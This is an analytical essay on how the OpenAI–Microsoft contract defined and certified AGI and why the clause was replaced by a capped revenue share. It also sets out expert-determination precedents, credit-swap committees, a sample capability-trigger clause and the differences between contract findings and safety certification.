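In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial measure. According to The Information, as quoted by Willison, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Algorithmage calls this higher tier "sufficient AGI". Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had reached this tier, and OpenAI could then sell or license all its technology to other cloud providers.

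Although the profit threshold was a number, certifying it would still have required a forecast, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits. It also measured earning potential rather than intelligence. A popular product with modest abilities could earn $100 billion, while a highly intelligent system might never do so if competition kept prices low. Microsoft's internal plans from early 2023 aimed for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is close enough to the reported total to suggest that "sufficient AGI" mostly meant that OpenAI could afford to pay Microsoft off.

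Both tiers were flawed because they relied on a party with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI's board could declare the lower tier by itself, although it stood to gain from AGI. The higher tier required the agreement of Microsoft, which stood to lose and could withhold it.

### Which rights depended on the panel

The October 2025 agreement dealt with that by having independent experts verify OpenAI's declaration. It also reduced what Microsoft would lose if the experts confirmed it. The table lists the terms OpenAI announced.

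| Right or duty | When it would end | Did it depend on the panel? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI | Yes, although OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first | Yes, until 2030 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API | "Until" AGI | Probably, but the announcement left open whether a declaration was enough |
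| Limits on the computing power of any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declared AGI | Apparently not |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | 2032, including models built after AGI | No |

The change in the last row was a large concession by OpenAI. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft would have lost access to AGI itself, but under the new terms it would keep using OpenAI's models for years afterwards. It would also keep its rights to the models' weights and architecture, which the agreement did not count as research methods. A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would still have ended the revenue share and probably the exclusivity, which were worth a great deal of money.

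The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It could protect Microsoft from a premature declaration, but neither Microsoft nor anyone else could ask it to rule on a system that OpenAI preferred not to declare AGI. Microsoft had little reason to want the power to request a ruling, since a finding of AGI would only have cost it money. The public might have wanted that power, but was not a party to the contract.

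The companies published almost nothing about how the panel would work. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they did not disclose the members, the criteria or the definition. They also announced no standard of proof, no list of evidence the panel could demand, no deadline and no route of appeal. The panel's legal status was also unclear, because "verified" could describe anything from a binding ruling to an opinion that either side could challenge in court.

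The release of the 2019 contract didn't settle which definition the panel would have used, since the companies had renegotiated at least twice by then. Their leaders had also lost interest in the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the agreement. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed companies' claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Nadella preferred to test for it by whether the world economy was growing at 10% a year, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. If that happened, official statistics would eventually show it, but a panel would still have to decide how much of the growth came from AI, and how much of AI's share came from OpenAI.

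OpenAI's own view of AGI had also changed by March 2025. It no longer regarded AGI as a single moment, and expected the first AGI to be "just one point" in a series of increasingly useful systems. This view is probably more accurate, but a contract that ends a payment at AGI requires a single moment. OpenAI had therefore agreed to a test that was nearly meaningless under its own view of the technology.

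### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. OpenAI had just announced a large investment by Amazon, which competes with Azure, so the two companies wanted to make clear that their existing terms still applied.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an amendment to those terms (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can now offer its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap.

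Neither company said explicitly that the AGI clause had been removed. Willison and The Verge inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) more cautiously called the phrase "an apparent reference" to the clause. The inference is very strong for the revenue share, which now lasts until a set date or sum is reached, whatever OpenAI builds. It is also strong for exclusivity, which the companies ended immediately, leaving nothing for a panel to end later. It is weaker for Microsoft's rights to the research methods, which the announcement doesn't mention. Those rights could still, in principle, expire early if a panel verified AGI.

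### Why both sides gave up the trigger

OpenAI gave up a chance to stop paying Microsoft early in exchange for a cap on the payments. That chance was hard to value, even for a company whose chief executive considered AGI close, because it depended on unknown experts accepting a contested claim, perhaps after years in court. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. Ars Technica gives the revenue share as 20%, so OpenAI would reach the cap after $38 billion / 0.2 = $190 billion of revenue that counts towards it.

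The timing also mattered because OpenAI had, according to a June report in Fortune (2026), confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Buyers of its shares would find a payment that ends whenever a secret panel recognises AGI much harder to price than a capped one. PitchBook's analysts thought that OpenAI could not cover its costs early enough without the cap.

OpenAI also needed to be free of Azure's exclusivity. Its February deal with Amazon had to split the business in two to work around that exclusivity. Azure kept the basic API, which handles each request separately, and Amazon got a new service in which AI agents remember earlier work. After April, OpenAI no longer had to keep the two apart.

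Microsoft gave up its exclusive position and accepted a cap on its income, but it no longer had to worry that OpenAI would end the payments by declaring AGI. Microsoft also gains when OpenAI finds new customers, because it holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion. A 10% rise in OpenAI's value would be worth $13.5 billion to Microsoft, more than a third of the total it can collect under PitchBook's figure for the cap.

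In principle, disagreement about when AGI would arrive should have made a deal harder. If OpenAI expected a finding in 2027 and Microsoft expected none before 2030, OpenAI would have expected its future payments to be small, Microsoft would have expected them to be large, and the two would have struggled to agree on a fair cap. They presumably agreed because both disliked the uncertainty more than they trusted their own forecasts, and because they could trade the cap against other terms. I infer this from the public terms, as neither company has published its reasons beyond a wish for simplicity and "certainty".

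### Whether Amazon's money depends on AGI

Amazon's deal with OpenAI may have included another AGI clause. Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion. During negotiations, The Information had reported that the other $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon’s $50B OpenAI Investment Tied to AGI Milestone or IPO*.

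The filings that GeekWire examined confirm half of that. Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, and can be forced to by a stock market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event". The second would give Amazon five business days to pay, but the companies have blacked out its definition. The commitment lapses at the end of 2028 if neither event has happened.

Altman told CNBC that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the hidden milestone is something other than AGI. That may be right, but his words don't quite exclude an AGI condition, because the reported Amazon condition would start a payment, whereas the Microsoft clause would have stopped payments at AGI. Nobody outside the deal can tell whether the milestone is a capability, a revenue target or something else.

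An OpenAI stock market listing could soon release the money without anyone ruling on the secret milestone. If OpenAI notifies Amazon that it has confidentially filed to go public, Amazon must buy all the remaining shares within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public filing, whichever is later. OpenAI made its confidential filing in June. A listing is a much better trigger than the milestone because a regulator's public records show whether a company has filed.

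### Experts whose answer is final

Businesses often have to agree in advance on how to settle a fact they may later dispute, such as the value of a building or the quality of a cargo. One common method is expert determination, in which a named outside expert decides the question and the contract binds the parties to the answer. It is usually quicker than going to court or arbitration. The expert can investigate independently and needn't hold a hearing unless the contract requires one.

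English courts rarely interfere with an expert's determination. In the 1970s case *Campbell v Edwards*, a landlord had agreed to take back a lease at a price set by a surveyor, who chose £10,000. The landlord then consulted two other surveyors, who valued the lease at £3,500 and £1,250. The Court of Appeal still held the landlord to the £10,000, because the first surveyor had acted honestly and done what the parties asked. To overturn a determination, the losing party generally needs to show fraud, collusion or a material departure from the expert's instructions. Showing that the expert was probably wrong is not enough.

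Under the rule about instructions, a more accurate finding can fail to bind the parties. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), a contract named the method that inspectors had to use to measure the density of a cargo of gas oil. The inspectors used a newer and more accurate method, and the Court of Appeal held that their finding was not binding. This is a serious problem for AI contracts, because a contract signed in 2026 might name a test that every model passes by 2028. The experts would then have to choose between using a better test, at the risk that their finding would not be binding, and giving a binding answer that nobody believed.

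Expert determination also works best for facts. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, generally limit an expert's authority to factual questions in the expert's field, unless the contract grants more. The meaning of "most economically valuable work" is arguably a question about the contract, so a judge might have to decide that part of a dispute even if the contract names a panel of computer scientists. Defining the trigger more precisely would leave fewer such questions for the judge.

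### Traders who rule on defaults

Financial markets have a standing system for a similar problem. A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as missing a payment. Thousands of swaps can depend on one borrower. Before 2009, each pair of traders had to agree on whether an event had happened, and different pairs could reach different answers. Since then, regional Determinations Committees, which the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) set up, have ruled for everyone who uses the standard contract.

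A full committee has 15 voting members, of which ten are dealers, mostly large banks, and five are investment firms. Under the committees' rules, a ruling that a credit event has occurred needs 80% of the votes, or 12 of 15. If the members fall short, the question goes to three outside reviewers. All three must disagree to overturn an answer that more than 60% of the members favoured, but two are enough if the members split more evenly. It seems sensible to make a vote of 11 to 4 harder to reverse than one of 8 to 7.

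The committees allow conflicts of interest that a smallpox commissioner would have found unacceptable. Members trade the swaps they rule on, and a bank that would lose money from a default can still vote. The rules require members to act in a commercially reasonable way and to have internal policies for managing conflicts, and the committees publish how each member voted. The system depends on having many members with different positions, so that no single bank's interest decides the result, and on those members facing one another again in the next case.

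It also depends on narrow questions. In June 2022 a committee ruled that Russia had suffered a credit event by failing to pay $1.9 million of interest. The committee did not have to decide whether Russia was bankrupt in any broader sense. The committees can also revisit a question when the facts change. On 1 March 2012 one of them ruled unanimously that Greece had not had a credit event. Eight days later, after Greece had used new legal powers to force a debt exchange on reluctant bondholders, it ruled unanimously that there had been one.

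An AGI panel for OpenAI and Microsoft could not have copied this arrangement. With only two parties, every member with a stake would have been on one side or the other, and the panel might have met only once. But a committee could make sense if many contracts used the same capability trigger, for instance if insurance policies excluded losses caused by models above a certain capability level. The parties could share the cost of good tests, and two insurers would not get different answers about the same model. Some members could then have a financial interest, although experts without one should probably hold enough seats to block a ruling.

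### A clause that two companies could use

Suppose a developer agrees to pay a cloud company 20% of its revenue until the developer's AI can outdo people at most work done on a computer. The illustrative clause below replaces "AGI" with something a panel can observe.

1. Trigger: The revenue share ends if one fixed version of a model beats experienced professionals on more than half of a sample of paid, computer-based projects. The model receives the brief that the professional received, gets no human help, and costs no more to run than the professional charged.
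2. Evidence: The panel draws 400 projects at random from work that clients in 20 listed occupations bought in the past year. A project that cost twice as much is twice as likely to enter the sample. Three judges compare the two pieces of work without knowing which is which, and the majority picks the better one. The panel may replace a faulty part of this method if it tells both companies before testing starts and gives its reasons.
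3. Appointment: Each company picks one member from a list that both approved when they signed. A professional body named in the contract appoints the chair. The companies split a fixed fee.
4. Access: The developer hands over the model, the logs and the results of any similar test it has run. If it withholds any of these, its declaration fails. If the cloud company withholds computing power that the test needs, the panel may rent it elsewhere at that company's expense.
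5. Deadline: The panel rules within 90 days of a declaration. If it doesn't, the professional body replaces it. The developer may make one declaration a year.
6. Standard of proof: The trigger is met only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's share of wins lies above 50%.
7. Interim position: The developer pays the disputed share into an escrow account, which a neutral third party holds. The winner receives the money with interest.
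8. Challenge: The ruling binds both companies. Within 30 days either may ask a court to set it aside for fraud, an undisclosed conflict of interest or a material departure from this clause. The panel may correct errors of arithmetic itself.

With 400 projects the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the model has to win about 55% of them. A model whose true win rate was 60% would pass about 98% of the time. One whose true win rate was 52% would pass only about 12% of the time, even though it met the definition. The test therefore favors the cloud company when the result is uncertain, which is reasonable because the developer chooses when to declare and can wait for a better model.

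The limit of one declaration a year also reduces the chance that a model passes by luck. A model that wins exactly half the time has about a 2.5% chance of passing on one try, but about a 12% chance of passing at least once if the developer can try five times with fresh samples.

Each company can pick one panel member for a contract threshold, because both sides with money at stake are then represented. The same rule would work poorly for a safety threshold, because the developer would have a sympathetic member on the panel and the public would not. The chair, who casts the deciding vote when the other two members disagree, should meet the stricter tests of independence described earlier for certifiers.

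The trial would cost very little compared with what depends on it. If each of the 400 projects cost $5,000 to obtain and each of three judges received $500 per project, the total would be $2.6 million before the panel's fee. If the developer earned $50 billion a year, about $2.5 billion would pass through escrow in 90 days. Exclusive rights can't be held in escrow, so the companies would have to decide in advance whether those rights continue during the 90 days. Continuing them is probably fairer, because a new cloud provider would be hard to remove after a negative ruling.

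This trigger still leaves out most of what people mean by AGI. It doesn't cover physical work or long jobs that no client buys as a single project. A developer could also train its model to impress judges. The two companies might accept these weaknesses because they know what they are signing, which would have been harder to know in 2019.

### A date or a sum of money instead

Most companies would do better without a contract clause that depends on a capability threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced theirs with a date and a sum of money, neither of which requires a panel to certify it.

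| Trigger | What someone has to check | How a party could manipulate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The calendar | It can't | Faster or slower progress than the parties expected |
| A sum of money | Audited accounts | By moving or relabelling revenue | The difference between a powerful AI and a popular one |
| A capability | The results of a trial | By timing the declaration or training for the test | Abilities outside the trial |

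Parties also dispute financial terms. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, another English case about expert determination, they could not agree on which sales counted towards the price of a company, and accountants had to decide. But unlike accountants, who have settled methods for counting sales, AI testers have no settled method for recognising AGI.

A capability trigger makes sense only when the parties care about the capability itself. If investors want a certain return before the payments stop, the contract should name the return. The reported 2023 measure came close to doing this and would have been clearer without the word "AGI". If a company wants time to build its own models, the contract can set a date. The original AGI clause was meant to keep a commercial partner's licence from covering a technology that OpenAI had promised in its charter would benefit everyone, and neither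 a return nor a date could do that. A fixed date might have given Microsoft the technology before anyone was ready, or withheld harmless models for years. The companies had largely abandoned that purpose by October 2025, since Microsoft's licence by then covered models built after AGI.

When the parties do need a capability trigger, they can combine it with a date. The revenue share in the example might end when the panel finds that the model has met the trigger or at the end of 2032, whichever comes first. The later the developer makes its declaration, the less money depends on the ruling and the less reason there is to dispute it.

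### Why a safety certifier should not reuse the finding

A government or a developer could be misled by treating a contract panel's ruling as evidence about safety, even if the panel was expensive and independent. This is partly because the contract measures average performance across many harmless skills. A model could do worse than professional accountants and designers and still help a novice make a pathogen, which takes only one dangerous skill.

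The burden of proof is also the reverse of that for a safety threshold. Suppose a model wins 53% of the 400 projects. The contract's trigger is not met, and the developer keeps paying. But a panel with no view either way before the trial should now think it about 88% likely that the model's true rate is above half. On a safety threshold, evidence of the same strength would lead to a finding of at least "cannot be excluded", and the safeguards would apply. Anyone who read the contract ruling as "not crossed" would mistake a finding that the developer had failed to prove its case for a finding that the model was safe.

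The developer's incentives also differ from those in a safety test. A developer that wants to stop paying a partner will give the panel its best model, best tools and most careful prompts, so a contract trial may show more of a model's ability than a safety test would. A contract that rewarded the developer for staying below a threshold would have the opposite effect. In both cases the parties can also settle by agreeing, for commercial reasons, that a model has or hasn't reached AGI. Their agreement binds them, but nobody else can learn from it what the model can do.

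Linking the two findings would make each harder to get right. If a ruling that ended the revenue share also triggered strict safeguards, the developer might delay its declaration, and the panel would know that its ruling affected far more than the two companies' finances. A better contract would let the panel share its logs with a safety certifier in confidence. A model that had just beaten professionals at more than half of a broad sample of work would be an obvious candidate for a full safety examination, with separate thresholds and a separate burden of proof.
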